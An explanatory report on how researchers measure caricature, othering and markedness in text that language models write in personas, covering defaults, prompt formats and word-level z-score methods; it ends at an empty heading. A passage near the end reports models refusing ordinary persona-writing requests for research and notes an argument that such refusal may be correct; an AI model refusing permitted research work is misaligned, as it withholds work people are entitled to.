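# Measuring caricature and othering in persona-generated text

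## What caricature, othering and markedness mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of almost anyone a user names, such as a Black woman, a conservative or an 80-year-old. Fiction writers use this ability, and social scientists have tried models as stand-ins for survey respondents, members of Reddit communities and Supreme Court justices. The resulting text can exaggerate what people think is typical of a group, or set the group apart from a default person who needs no label. Researchers have since built measures of both problems, using terms from linguistics, sociology and the theory of cartoons.

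Two self-descriptions written by GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced, show what prompted the work. Both come from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), which collected self-descriptions of imagined people from fifteen groups defined by race and gender. In one, a Black woman looks in the mirror and describes her hair as "a riot of textured coils" and a "gravity-defying halo". Her eyes sparkle with strength and resilience, and she loves the "crown" passed down from "generations of strong Black women". In the other, a White man looks in the mirror and notices pale skin that reddens when he is careless with his sunscreen.

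The other text is a forum comment. For *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write what a nonbinary person might post on the topic "how to read guitar music". The invented guitarist reports "a really empowering journey" that "transcends the limits of gender", and thanks the guitar community for being so accepting. The comment doesn't mention notes, staves or chords. When the researchers used "man" in the same prompt instead, GPT-4 wrote about a guide with clear steps and helpful images, and about growing more confident with sheet music.

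Neither text is hostile, and a real person might have written either. A single reading is enough to see the problem with the guitar post, where talk of identity has displaced the topic. The problem with the mirror scene shows up only when words are counted across many texts. In the ninety texts that GPT-4 produced for Black women, "crown", "coils", "resilience" and even "gravity" recurred often enough to distinguish those texts statistically from the ones about White people and the ones about men. Thinking of her hair as a crown could be part of one woman's character, but the model repeats the image so often that it becomes a formula.

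### Persona, stereotype, essentialism, othering

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues define a persona as a portrayal, in ordinary language, of an imagined individual who belongs to some demographic group. They borrowed the word from sociolinguistics and design. Sociolinguists use it for something that a speaker puts together in the moment and that is more malleable than an identity, while designers use it for a hypothetical user of a product. Here it means the imagined person and, where the context makes this clear, the text about that person.

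The two 2023 papers, which share a first author, define "stereotype" differently. *Marked Personas* limits stereotypes to traits with a documented, broad association with a group, "in ways that reify existing social hierarchies". *CoMPosT* uses a broader definition that includes any generalisation about the characteristics of a social category, and treats its harm or usefulness as dependent on context. The idea that White men play golf would be a stereotype under the *CoMPosT* definition and a doubtful case under the *Marked Personas* one. Neither definition mentions accuracy, so a trait may be fairly common in a group and still be a stereotype of it.

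*White Noise* (Trechter and Bucholtz, 2001), an introduction to a set of anthropological studies of language and whiteness, describes essentialism as the assumption of "unity, stability, and homogeneity" across everyone in an identity category. This goes further than attributing a trait, because it treats a few fixed features as defining every member. Trechter and Bucholtz add that using an identity category does not in itself essentialise it, because speakers themselves cannot do without such categories. A persona-generated text in which a Black woman mentions being Black is not essentialist on that basis alone.

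Othering means portraying a group as essentially different from another group that the writer considers normal. Cheng and colleagues hold that essentialising portrayals foster othering. The two usually occur together, but essentialism concerns how alike a group's members are to one another, while othering concerns how different the group is from everybody else. A model that made every accountant careful and dull would essentialise accountants without portraying them as strange. Comparing a group's texts with a default can therefore reveal distance from the default but cannot show whether the group's own texts are all the same.

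### Markedness

The idea of a default person began in linguistics. English adds *-s* to make a noun plural, so linguists call *dogs* the marked form and *dog* the unmarked one. Nikolai Trubetzkoy developed the idea for speech sounds. *The Sense of Grammar* recounts that he treated the long vowel in a long-short pair as the marked one. Roman Jakobson extended the scheme to grammar and vocabulary in 1932. Vocabulary shows most clearly that the two forms are unequal, because the unmarked word can refer to the whole range or to one end of it. A *lion* may be of either sex, while a *lioness* can only be female. Similarly, "How old are you?" presupposes nothing about the answer, while "How young are you?" presupposes youth.

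Cheng and colleagues credit the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss with extending markedness beyond grammar in 1963, and the linguist Linda Waugh with applying it to gender and race. The linguist Joan Bybee notes that Jakobson himself thought the asymmetry pervaded culture as well as language. In *Marked and unmarked* (1982), Waugh argued that students of signs had relied too much on the model of speech sounds and would get further with a model drawn from meaning. On her account, masculinity tends to be the default gender, and American texts typically state people's race only when they are not White. In *Taken for Granted* (2018), a review of the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel's book of that title, Macrae gives the everyday examples of "working mom", which has no matching "working dad", and "disabled toilets" in buildings without any "able-bodied" ones.

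Scholars also tend to focus on the marked. Brekhus (1998), in *Sociology of the unmarked*, complained that American sociologists gave most of their attention to the politically salient and the unusual, although the unmarked makes up the vast majority of social life. A measure that reports only how marked groups differ from a default has the same focus to some degree.

Which group counts as the default can also change. Trechter and Bucholtz describe whiteness as "opposite and unequal" to the categories around it, and say that in ideology it counts as an absence of culture and colour. But whiteness becomes visible in some settings. One study in their collection describes a California high school where nerds were considered uncool and therefore excessively white. Anyone measuring markedness therefore has to decide which group is unmarked in the setting being studied.

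A marked group is one that people name or explain when they mention it, and an unmarked group is one that they assume when no group is stated. The prompts in *Marked Personas* label the White man as explicitly as the Black woman. If the output is still a plain description for one and a personal account of identity for the other, the wording of the prompt is unlikely to be the reason.

### Caricature

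The later measures draw on a definition of caricature from a study of drawings. *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition* (Perkins, 1975) defines a caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". This definition requires both exaggeration and individuation, which each depend on a scale (such as nose length), a norm, or normal point, on that scale, and a population.

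A drawing exaggerates a feature when the subject's true measurement lies between the norm and the measurement in the drawing. With *n* for the norm, *t* for the truth and *d* for the drawing, either *n* < *t* < *d* or *d* < *t* < *n*. Suppose the average nose is 5 centimetres long and the subject's is 6. A drawing that shows it as 8 exaggerates it, one that shows it as 5.5 understates it, and one that shows it as 4 wrongly makes it shorter than average. A caricaturist can also exaggerate a feature by shrinking it, such as by making a weak chin weaker.

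A norm distinguishes individuals when it divides the population, as an average does. Perkins uses a norm of zero to show how exaggeration can fail to do this. If a cartoon style lengthens every nose, the norm is in effect a nose of zero length, so everybody is above it and the long noses distinguish nobody. The population matters just as much. In Perkins's example, whether Gulliver is a giant or a pygmy depends on whether he is among pygmies or giants.

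These conditions explain why a total distortion is not a caricature. If a child draws a monster and writes "teacher" underneath, the drawing doesn't exaggerate any feature the teacher has. Perkins describes a caricature as two descriptions in one: a set of measurements, which viewers know is false, and a statement of tendencies, such as a nose being long or a chin weak compared with other people's, which has to be true. A recognisable difference is not enough either. An accurate photograph distinguishes its subject from everyone else without exaggerating anything, and so does a portrait that omits detail to emphasise the structure of a face. Similarly, for text, Cheng and colleagues point out in *CoMPosT* that opinions on some topics really do differ between groups, so a simulated conservative who can be distinguished from a simulated liberal on gun control may not be a caricature.

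Perkins also rejected most of what other writers had added to the definition. Caricature need not be funny, since the Nazi drawings of Jews were too vicious for that. Nor must it pick on defects, since the artist Oscar Berger drew benign caricatures of public figures with their cooperation. So the mirror scene can be a caricature even though its tone is flattering.

He also noticed that viewers who recognise the true part of a caricature tend to accept the rest, including claims about character that they cannot check. If that carries over to writing, a few accurate details about hair and skin could make the resilience easier to believe. *CoMPosT* also cites psychological work finding that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience of, and gives this as a reason not to judge simulations by how believable they seem.

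Perkins's definition of caricature does not extend easily from individuals to groups. He confined it to individuals, real or fictional, and warned that one could not simply replace "individual" with "class", because caricatures of classes involve more complex relations and need a more general notion of exaggeration. One difficulty is that noses vary within a group, so there is no single true measurement for a drawing to exaggerate. *CoMPosT* avoids this problem by taking the group's defining characteristics from text that GPT-4 writes when the prompt names the group and no topic. A caricature of nonbinary people, in this sense, exaggerates the model's own portrayal of them. Only a comparison with human writing could show whether that portrayal resembles nonbinary people.

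Caricature and stereotype often coincide, and a caricature may depict a stereotype, but each can occur alone. When GPT-4 was asked for a forum comment by a woman, with no topic given, it produced a delighted review of a new vacuum cleaner that had made her cleaning routine easier. This is a plain stereotype, yet the "woman" texts in *CoMPosT* had low caricature scores, because the method measures how far a persona takes over a text, not whether the text contains stereotypes. The guitarist's post is arguably the reverse case. The idea that nonbinary people value acceptance hardly supports a hierarchy, so on the narrower definition the post may contain no stereotype, even though it is the clearest caricature in the paper.

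### Two senses of individuation

In Perkins's second condition, to individuate something is to tell it apart from its background. For Perkins, that meant telling one face from many others. In measuring personas, it means telling a group's texts from the texts a model writes for a plain "person". The word is easy to misread because, in discussions of prejudice, individuating someone often means treating them as an individual rather than as a specimen of their group.

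The two senses of individuation can conflict. If a model answered every request for a Black woman with the same paragraph, a reader could identify those texts without error, but none would describe a particular person. From here on, this report uses individuation only in the first sense, distinguishability from the default. It calls differences among the texts for one group within-group variation, which needs its own measures.

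### Comparing words and comparing embeddings

Most of the measures belong to one of two families. In the first, researchers gather texts about a marked group and texts about an unmarked one, count the words in each, and keep those that are significantly more frequent in the marked group's texts. Cheng and colleagues call their version Marked Words. It doesn't require a predefined list of stereotypes, so it can find words that nobody thought to look for, such as "gravity". Anyone can read the resulting list and dispute it, but someone still has to interpret it. The method also counts words without their context, so "strong" is the same word whether it describes a woman, a jawline or coffee.

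The second family compares whole texts using sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a program computes from a piece of text. The program is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, even when they share few words. Researchers treat each list as an arrow from a common starting point and compare two texts by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the lists' matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

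A toy example with two numbers per text illustrates the arithmetic. The first number tracks talk of guitar playing, and the second tracks talk of gender. In a real embedding, individual numbers don't have such clear meanings.

| Text | Embedding | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The chord charts made sheet music easy." | (5, 0) | 5 |
| B: "As a nonbinary guitarist, I play beyond gender norms." | (3, 4) | 5 |
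| C: "As a nonbinary person, I hope for a more accepting world." | (0, 2) | 2 |

For A and B, the products add up to 5 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 15, and dividing by 5 × 5 gives 0.6. For B and C, they add up to 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8, and dividing by 5 × 2 gives 0.8. Text B is supposed to be about the guitar, but it is closer to C, which never mentions one. Doubling C to (0, 4) would leave the 0.8 unchanged, because only direction counts.

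*CoMPosT* uses such comparisons to test whether a classifier can separate a persona from the default and to score how exaggerated the persona is. It first uses a word comparison to choose the two ends of the scale on which it places each text, so it does not belong purely to the second family. Embeddings capture phrasing and context that a word count discards, but they are harder to interpret. A cosine of 0.8 does not show which words produced it. The embedding model was also trained on human text, with whatever defaults that text contains.

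## Choosing the groups, the default and the prompts

Every score for a persona compares its text with some other text, so a researcher has to choose that other text before counting anything. If a model gives White personas blue eyes and Black personas coiled hair, a researcher who takes White as the default will report that coiled hair marks Black personas. Reversing the roles would make blue eyes the reported finding, from the same texts. Changing how the prompts state a persona's identity can also move a score by more than the gap between two groups.

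### Choosing a default

Researchers have used a named dominant group, an unlabelled "person", and all the other groups in the data pooled together.

*Marked Personas* uses named groups, with White as the default race and man as the default gender. To find the words that mark Asian women, Cheng and colleagues compare the texts about them with two pools: all the model's texts about White people, and all its texts about men. They keep the words that are significantly more frequent in the texts about Asian women than in either pool. With 90 texts per group, the first pool has 270 texts and the second has 450. Neither pool is limited to White men, because two thirds of the texts about White people describe women or nonbinary people, and four fifths of the texts about men describe men who are not White.

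Labeling both groups is an advantage here, but researchers have to choose the unmarked, or default, group in advance. Cheng and colleagues list this as a limitation because a better method would infer the default from the data. They justify choosing White and man as defaults by citing earlier studies of English web text, and they accept that another powerful group could be the default elsewhere.

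Using an unlabelled "person" as the default spares the researcher from ranking the groups. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng and colleagues compare each persona's output with the output of the same prompt using "person" instead, as in "A person posted the following comment", so men and White people get scores too. But a labelled prompt differs from this default both in naming a group at all and in which group it names. People seldom state their race in a comment about guitar music unless it is relevant, so a model trained on their writing may produce text that treats a stated race as relevant. Comparing a Black persona's score with a White persona's, as well as with the default, would remove some of that effect.

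Comparing one group's texts with those of all the other groups pooled together avoids the need for a default. *Marked Personas* checked its word lists this way, by training a classifier to pick out each group's texts from all the rest. Average accuracy was 0.96 on GPT-4's texts and 0.92 on GPT-3.5's. However, researchers choose which groups go into the pool, and this one was about one third nonbinary, which matches no actual population. High accuracy also doesn't show that a group is othered, since a model could write about White men in a very recognisable way and still treat them as normal.

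The two kinds of comparison can rank groups in opposite orders. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, ran both on the same texts. When compared with White and male defaults, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had more marked words than the other racial groups, and nonbinary personas had more than the other genders. The classifier, which compared each group with all the others, identified White and male personas most easily and nonbinary personas least easily. Anyone who reports that a model's portrayal of a group is "distinctive" therefore needs to state which groups it was compared with.

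### Who "a person" is

Choosing "person" as the default does not make it neutral. *CoMPosT* warns that English speakers often conflate the word with "man", and that the same conflation appears in web text and language models. It cites a 2022 study by Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, "Based on billions of words on the Internet, people = men".

Much of the evidence on race comes from image models. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) summarises two studies. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found that CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, tends to label White and male faces "person" and to specify race or gender for others. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) found that the images Stable Diffusion generated for the prompt "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men and least resembled nonbinary people and people from outside the West.

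Balestri then tested two commercial generators available in January 2026, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He asked each for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times per wording, for 3,200 images in total. Both generators defaulted to White people, who made up over 96% of the people each one produced. But Gemini favoured female-presenting people and GPT favoured male-presenting ones, so at least in pictures, the male default depended on the model.

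These results apply only partly to text. A photorealistic face must have a skin colour, but a forum comment need not indicate its writer's race or gender. Image generators show which traits a model chooses when it has to specify them, which a text model may never do. *CoMPosT* therefore describes its default as specific to the model and the setting. Before relying on that default, a researcher could check the default texts for pronouns, names and other signs of who the "person" is.

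### What a default can hide

Comparing two sets of texts hides whatever they have in common. Suppose a model mentions sport in 40 of 100 comments written as "a man", 40 of 100 as "a person" and 10 of 100 as "a woman". The man differs from the woman by 30 percentage points but not from the person. Using "a person" as the default therefore makes it look as if the model doesn't portray men distinctively, and makes the woman seem unusual. If all three figures were 40, only a comparison with human writing could reveal that the model overuses sport as a topic.

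Something like this happened with GPT-3.5. *Marked Personas* found that the model used "tall" and "athletic", both on a published list of American stereotypes about Black people, for White personas as well as Black ones. Neither word appeared on the paper's list of words marking Black personas. *CoMPosT* raises a similar difficulty, since its least caricatured personas were those that earlier studies had identified as the implicit defaults of language models. A low caricature score for "man" could mean that the model portrays men fairly, or that it already defaults to a man when the prompt mentions only a person.

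Studies outside the United States may need different defaults. *Marked Personas* covers only English text and judges it against American stereotypes. Researchers studying Korean text would have little reason to assume that White people, rather than Asian people, are the unmarked group.

Grammatical gender creates another problem. French speakers use masculine nouns for mixed groups or for people of unknown gender, and psychologists have found that readers of these "masculine generics" tend to picture men. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, put general questions in French to six language models and found masculine generics in about 28% of replies when the questions had none, and about 79% when they did.

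This makes the default in a persona study sensitive to the choice of a single noun. *CoMPosT* treats "person" and "user" as interchangeable defaults, which works in English. In French, *une personne* can be anybody, but a user is either *un utilisateur* or *une utilisatrice*. If a researcher chose the masculine form, the default would be male, or at least grammatically masculine, and the scores for women would partly reflect that choice.

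### Nine ways to prompt a persona

Prompts also vary in how they introduce the group. Lutz and colleagues reviewed 47 papers that used language models to simulate people, 44 of which described the persona in ordinary language. Thirty papers assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), 14 used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and 4 used an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about itself. To signal the identity, 26 papers used an explicit phrase such as "Hispanic woman", 12 used categories like those on a form (a person of gender "female"), and 4 used names such as "Ms. Garcia". Some papers used more than one method.

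The researchers then crossed the three role formats with the three ways of signalling identity, which gave nine types of prompt. They wrote each type in two phrasings and applied them to 15 groups, combining five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. They tested five open models: two Llama models from Meta, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and one Gemma model from Google. Each model generated self-descriptions and social media bios, with 100 responses per prompt. For the name prompts, the researchers used ten surnames per racial or ethnic group and collected ten responses for each. The models also answered 100 Pew Research Center survey questions as members of eight groups, because the survey data did not cover nonbinary or Middle Eastern respondents.

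Some groups had worse results than others, but less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. With the other factors held constant, Hispanic personas had between 3 and 14 more marked words than White ones in four of the five models. Middle Eastern personas had between 2 and 4 more in three models, and Black and Asian personas showed no clear difference from White ones in any model. Nonbinary personas had significantly more marked words than male ones in only one model, but their texts were significantly more similar to each other than male personas' texts were in four.

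Part of the Hispanic result is due to language. Averaged over all models and prompts, about a tenth of the self-descriptions for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with under 1% for any other racial group. The rate varied widely with the prompt. The larger OLMo model switched language in 98.8% of its self-descriptions when asked in the third person to think of someone explicitly called Hispanic, and in none when the same label was given in an interview. The ten most frequent marked words for Hispanic men include *la*, *mi*, *hombre* and *que*. Counting marked words treats *que* (Spanish for "that") the same as "salsa", so answering in Spanish raises the count even when the content is ordinary.

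For the survey, Lutz and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move between answers, and how far, for a model's answers to match the real group's. A perfect match scores 0, and random answers scored 0.25. The smaller OLMo model did best, averaging 0.13. The largest Llama model and Gemma mostly did no better than random answers. In 88% of cases, that Llama model put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option, whereas members of real groups nearly always disagree. All five models came closest to the opinions of Black Americans and were furthest from those of White Americans, the default group for word counts.

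The table shows how the scores changed when the researchers replaced an explicit label with a name, or a direct instruction with an interview. Semantic diversity here is the average distance between the embeddings of texts for the same group, so a higher figure means more varied texts.

| Measure | Name instead of explicit label | Interview instead of direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words | 4.5 to 18.9 fewer | 3.5 to 15.3 fewer |
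| Classifier accuracy | 0.013 to 0.042 lower | 0.017 to 0.032 lower |
| Semantic diversity | 0.021 to 0.068 higher | 0.018 to 0.041 higher in three models, no clear change in two |
| Texts not in English | 2.7 to 8.2 points lower | 2.7 to 5.8 points lower in three models, no clear change in two |
| Opinion distance | 0.010 lower in one model, 0.005 higher in one, no clear change in three | 0.006 to 0.019 lower in four models, no clear change in one |

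These effects on marked words are large. By the same estimates, the largest Llama model produced about 26 marked words for a White man's self-description under a direct, explicit prompt, and using a name removed 14 of them. Form-like categories removed only 2 to 6 words, and the third person made little consistent difference. Rewording a prompt without changing its type had a significant effect on marked words in only one model, so incidental wording is unlikely to explain the results.

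### Do names reduce stereotyping or hide the group?

Lutz and colleagues conclude that names and interviews give less stereotyped portrayals. For names, the result could also arise because the model doesn't recognize the intended group. "Hispanic woman" states the group, but "Ms. Johnston", one of the names they chose for White women, could belong to a woman of any race. If a model guesses the group wrongly or doesn't guess, its texts for different groups will become more alike and contain fewer marked words, even though its stereotypes are intact.

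Some names didn't evoke the intended group. The surnames for Black personas included Jeanbaptiste, Pierrelouis, Diallo and Mensah, and one response made Mr. Jeanbaptiste "a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". He may well be a less clichéd character than the model would have written for "a Black man", but he isn't the Black American the researchers had in mind. A list of names can also mix nationalities within a group. The Asian list includes Nguyen, Kim and Patel, so a cliché that the model attaches to only one nationality is less likely to reach statistical significance across the whole set.

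Unless the researchers rebalanced the data, the classifier's high accuracy is only weak evidence that the texts still gave the group away, which would count against the rival reading. Accuracy dropped by 0.042 at most and generally stayed above 0.9. But with 15 groups of equal size, a classifier that always answered "not this group" would be right 14 times out of 15, or 93% of the time. For the largest Llama model, names lowered accuracy from roughly 1.00 to 0.96, more than half of the way to that 93% baseline.

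The survey results are harder to interpret. If names conveyed the group and removed only the clichés, the models' answers might move closer to the group's real opinions, and they did in one model out of five. If names conveyed almost nothing, the answers should have become worse, but they became clearly worse in only one model. Two of the five were already performing at about chance, so they had little accuracy to lose.

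Using ten surnames might make a set of texts more varied merely because it means using ten different prompts. Lutz and colleagues ruled this out by also measuring diversity within each surname and averaging, which gave very similar results. This check doesn't show whether each surname on its own signalled the group.

How much the rival reading matters depends on what a researcher wants. Lutz and colleagues hold that models should not make self-descriptions differ solely by race or gender, and on that view a weaker signal is not a defect. A prompt that omitted the group would presumably do even better by that standard, but it would be useless for simulating anyone in particular. To settle the matter, researchers could ask each model what race and gender it infers from each name, keep only the names for which its answer matches the intended group, and count the marked words again. Until then,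 the evidence supports using names to reduce clichés, but it is weaker on whether names produce a better portrait of the group.

The finding on interviews is better supported. Two of the three interview prompts state the group explicitly, in lines such as "I am Hispanic", so a weak signal of group identity cannot explain the improvement with those two. The interview format also brought survey answers closer to people's real opinions in four of five models.

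### How many texts are enough

Models give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers have to collect many. *Marked Personas* used 90 texts per group from each model, 15 for each of six prompts. *CoMPosT* used 100 for each combination of persona and topic and justified the number with a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. The target was an 80% chance of detecting the smallest differences the researchers had seen.

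The calculation starts from the effect size, *d*, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. For the individuation score, the lowest average was 0.65, chance is 0.5, and the highest standard deviation was 0.2, so *d* is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. For the exaggeration score, the lowest average among the heavily caricatured simulations was 0.23, compared with 0 for no exaggeration, and the highest standard deviation was 0.37, which makes *d* about 0.62. The usual approximation for the sample size in each of two groups is

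*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm (an alpha of 0.05) and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. This gives 28 texts for individuation and 41 for exaggeration, exactly the figures in *CoMPosT*. The paper prints alpha as 0.5, which has to be a misprint. An alpha of 0.5 would replace 1.96 with 0.67, and the answers would be 9 and 12.

The calculation's inputs are a more serious concern. An individuation score is a classifier's accuracy over a whole batch of texts, so a single text does not have one. The standard deviation of 0.2 therefore seems to describe how scores vary between batches, and the calculation would then give a number of batches, not texts.

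*CoMPosT* combines 100 persona texts with 100 default texts and holds back a fifth of them, or 40 texts, to test the classifier. If the classifier were only guessing, its accuracy on 40 texts would fall between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of tests, so a single score of 0.65 is barely distinguishable from luck. The paper's main claims rest on averages over dozens of topics, which vary much less, but a researcher interested in one persona on one topic would want more texts.

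Sample size also affects the number of marked words. Smaller differences reach significance in a larger sample, so 1,000 texts from a model would yield a longer list than 90 texts from the same model. The lengths of two lists are comparable only when the samples are of similar size.

### Removing labels and refusals

Models often repeat the label from the prompt. If a comment opens "As a nonbinary guitarist", a classifier that identifies the persona from the word "nonbinary" reveals nothing about stereotypes. *Marked Personas* therefore used an existing list of terms to remove pronouns and explicit references to gender, race or ethnicity before training its classifier. It kept these words for its word lists, where readers can skip results such as "her" and "asian".

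Lutz and colleagues searched each response for names, pronouns and labels from its prompt and replaced them with a placeholder. If a persona prompted only as "Ms. Garcia" calls herself Hispanic, the word presumably stays in the text because it was not in her prompt, whereas they would have removed it if the prompt had called her Hispanic. This would raise the counts of marked words for name prompts, so the finding that those counts were still lower is slightly more convincing.

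Deleting labels can also remove too much. A program that strips "black" from every text about a Black woman will remove it from "black coffee" in those texts but not in texts about other groups. Deletion also misses words that imply the label, such as "hijab" or "pronouns". Before looking at the scores, the researcher has to judge whether those words should count as stereotypes or as further labels.

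A model may also refuse to write the persona. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues tried six differently worded prompts on ChatGPT. The phrase "language model", which typically came from a refusal, appeared in 0%, 0%, 77%, 67%, 100% and 100% of the outputs. In one refusal, ChatGPT wrote that describing a White man on the basis of his race "promotes stereotyping and discrimination". The researchers analysed only the outputs from the two prompts that never produced the phrase, and found much the same patterns as in the other models.

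Researchers have to discard refusals before counting words, or "language" and "model" would rank among a group's traits. But refusals are also a result, and if a study reports only the remaining texts, a model that refused nine requests in ten can look the same as one that refused none. Cheng and colleagues recommend studying refusal as a possible right answer, arguing that a model may be unable to produce a persona from a demographic label without using stereotypes.

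Refusals can also distort comparisons between prompts. Lutz and colleagues used another language model to flag responses that refused the task or lapsed into talking as an AI, and it agreed with human annotators on all 300 responses they checked. In three of their five models, at most 2.4% of responses were flagged. For Gemma, the rate reached 100% for some combinations of prompt and persona, especially interviews with nonbinary personas, leaving no usable texts. Fewer words can reach statistical significance in a smaller sample, so an interview prompt that provokes refusals may appear to reduce stereotyping mainly because it leaves fewer texts to analyze. This could explain some of Gemma's drop of 15 marked words with interview prompts, but not the drops of 3.5 to 11.6 words in the three models that rarely gave such responses.

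## Finding the words that mark a group

After removing refusals and repeated labels, a researcher has texts about a marked group and texts about an unmarked group, which together contain several thousand different words. To decide which words mark the group, several persona studies use a method from political science. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) developed it in *Fightin' Words* to find the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in the United States Senate, and tried each step on speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000.

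### Why simpler comparisons fail

The crudest approach is to subtract one side's count of a word from the other's. This favours whichever side talks more, so in the Senate speeches on abortion, "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words. Dividing each count by the side's total number of words removes that advantage, but "to" then dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican list, because the counts of very common words can differ a lot by chance alone. Deleting function words such as "the" doesn't solve the problem, because any very common word can cause it. Deleting them would also move "Senate" up the list, though it is merely a common word in the Senate, and discard "her", which matters in a debate about abortion.

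Ratios have the opposite fault of ranking rare words too high. A word's odds are its count divided by the count of all other words, and an odds ratio divides one side's odds by the other's. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of Democrats, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was 7.4. A word that only one side used has an infinite ratio. Adding half an occurrence to every count makes the ratios finite, but Monroe and colleagues still found "Chinese" and "bankruptcy" among the words ranked most partisan. Bankruptcy came up because a Democratic senator wanted to stop clinic protesters from using it to avoid fines, but it was hardly central to the debate. Setting a minimum count helps little, because the rarest words that qualify then move to the top.

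Suppose a model writes 10,000 words about a marked group and 10,000 about an unmarked one. The table gives invented counts for three words and scores them in three ways. The log-odds ratio is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so it is 0 when a word is equally frequent in both texts, and swapping the texts only changes its sign.

| Word | Marked text | Unmarked text | Difference | Log-odds ratio, 0.5 added | *z* |
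|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 600 | 560 | 40 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| heritage | 40 | 8 | 32 | 1.56 | 3.7 |
| lantern | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.2 |

The difference ranks "the" first, the log-odds ratio ranks "lantern" first, and only *z* ranks "heritage" first.

### From counts to a *z*-score

The method begins with a prior, which is what the researcher expects before looking at the data. Monroe and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, a standard way to express expectations about proportions that add up to 1, such as each word's share of a text. It works like adding imaginary text to both sides of the comparison. A flat prior adds the same small count for every word. An informative prior adds more for words that are common in general, so "the" gets a larger count than "lantern".

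Monroe and colleagues based their informative prior on word frequencies from Senate speeches on all topics. They scaled it to 500 words per party per day, about what each party said daily on an average topic. This imaginary text pulls both parties' estimated rates for a word towards the same general rate, so a difference stays large only if the word occurs many times in the real speeches. With this prior, "the", "of" and "not" dropped out of the top twenty Republican words, and "infant", "brutal" and "alive" entered.

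Let *y*₁ be the word's count in the marked text and *n*₁ the total number of words in that text, with *y*₂ and *n*₂ for the unmarked text. The prior adds *a* occurrences of the word and *A* words in total to each side. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

*δ* = log[(*y*₁ + *a*) / (*n*₁ + *A* − *y*₁ − *a*)] − log[(*y*₂ + *a*) / (*n*₂ + *A* − *y*₂ − *a*)]

Its variance, which measures how much *δ* would move around by luck, is approximately

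*v* = 1/(*y*₁ + *a*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *a*)

Rare words have small counts, so their variance *v* is large. Dividing *δ* by the square root of *v* gives the *z*-score, which lowers the rank of words like "lantern".

If the prior for "heritage" is 10 occurrences in 10,000 words, the marked side then has 50 occurrences in 20,000 words and the unmarked side has 18, so *δ* is 1.02. The variance is 1/50 + 1/18, or 0.076. Dividing *δ* by the square root of the variance, 0.27, gives a *z* of about 3.7. This is above 1.96, the usual cut-off for a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, so "heritage" would be a marked word.

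Changing the prior or the amount of text changes this result, even though "heritage" is still five times as frequent in the marked text as in the unmarked text.

| Text on each side | Prior | *δ* | √*v* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 10 in 10,000 | 1.02 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 words | 100 in 100,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 words | 10 in 10,000 | 1.52 | 0.12 | 13.1 |

Making the prior ten times as heavy almost removes the word from the list, while using ten times as much text more than triples its score. So *z* measures how certain a difference is, not how large it is. With a million words on each side and the lighter prior, a word that occurs 4,400 times in one set and 4,000 times in the other has a *z* of about 4.4. That is higher than the 3.7 for "heritage", although the difference is only 10%.

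The number of marked words therefore depends on both the prior and the sample size, so two groups' totals are comparable only if the groups match on both. Monroe and colleagues proposed *z* mainly for ranking words. They showed the 1.96 cut-off as one possible way to select words, but considered it unclear where to separate the words that matter from those that don't.

### The rule for intersectional groups

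For a group defined by race alone, Cheng and colleagues compare its texts with those about White people and keep every word with a *z* above 1.96. For a group defined by gender alone, they compare its texts with those about men. For Black women and Asian women, a word has to pass both tests. They use all the other texts in their dataset as the prior.

The rule removes words that distinguish Black women from only one of the two defaults. For example, "strong" is on GPT-4's lists for both Black personas and men, so it is unlikely to distinguish Black women from men. It is not among the words that Cheng and colleagues print for Black women.

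However, the rule doesn't isolate what is specific to Black women. Suppose "graceful" occurs once in half of the texts about women of every race, and once in 5% of all other texts. Texts about Black women then have a rate of 0.5 per text. Only a third of the texts about White people are about women, so their overall rate is 0.2, and the rate for men is 0.05. "Graceful" passes both tests and becomes a marked word for Black women, although the model uses it just as often for White women. "Her" and "beauty" are on GPT-4's lists both for women in general and for Black women. To find words specific to Black women, a researcher would also have to compare texts about them with texts about White women and texts about Black men.

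A word passes both tests if the smaller of its two *z*-scores exceeds 1.96. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, rank words by this smaller score, which favours words with solid evidence in both comparisons over words with overwhelming evidence in only one. They study AI agents rather than personas, and look for words in a second model's guidance that are associated with an agent changing its mind in two test environments. "Fails" scored 48.9 in one environment and 14.7 in the other, so it ranked below "without", which scored 38.8 and 34.6.

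### Words that pass by chance

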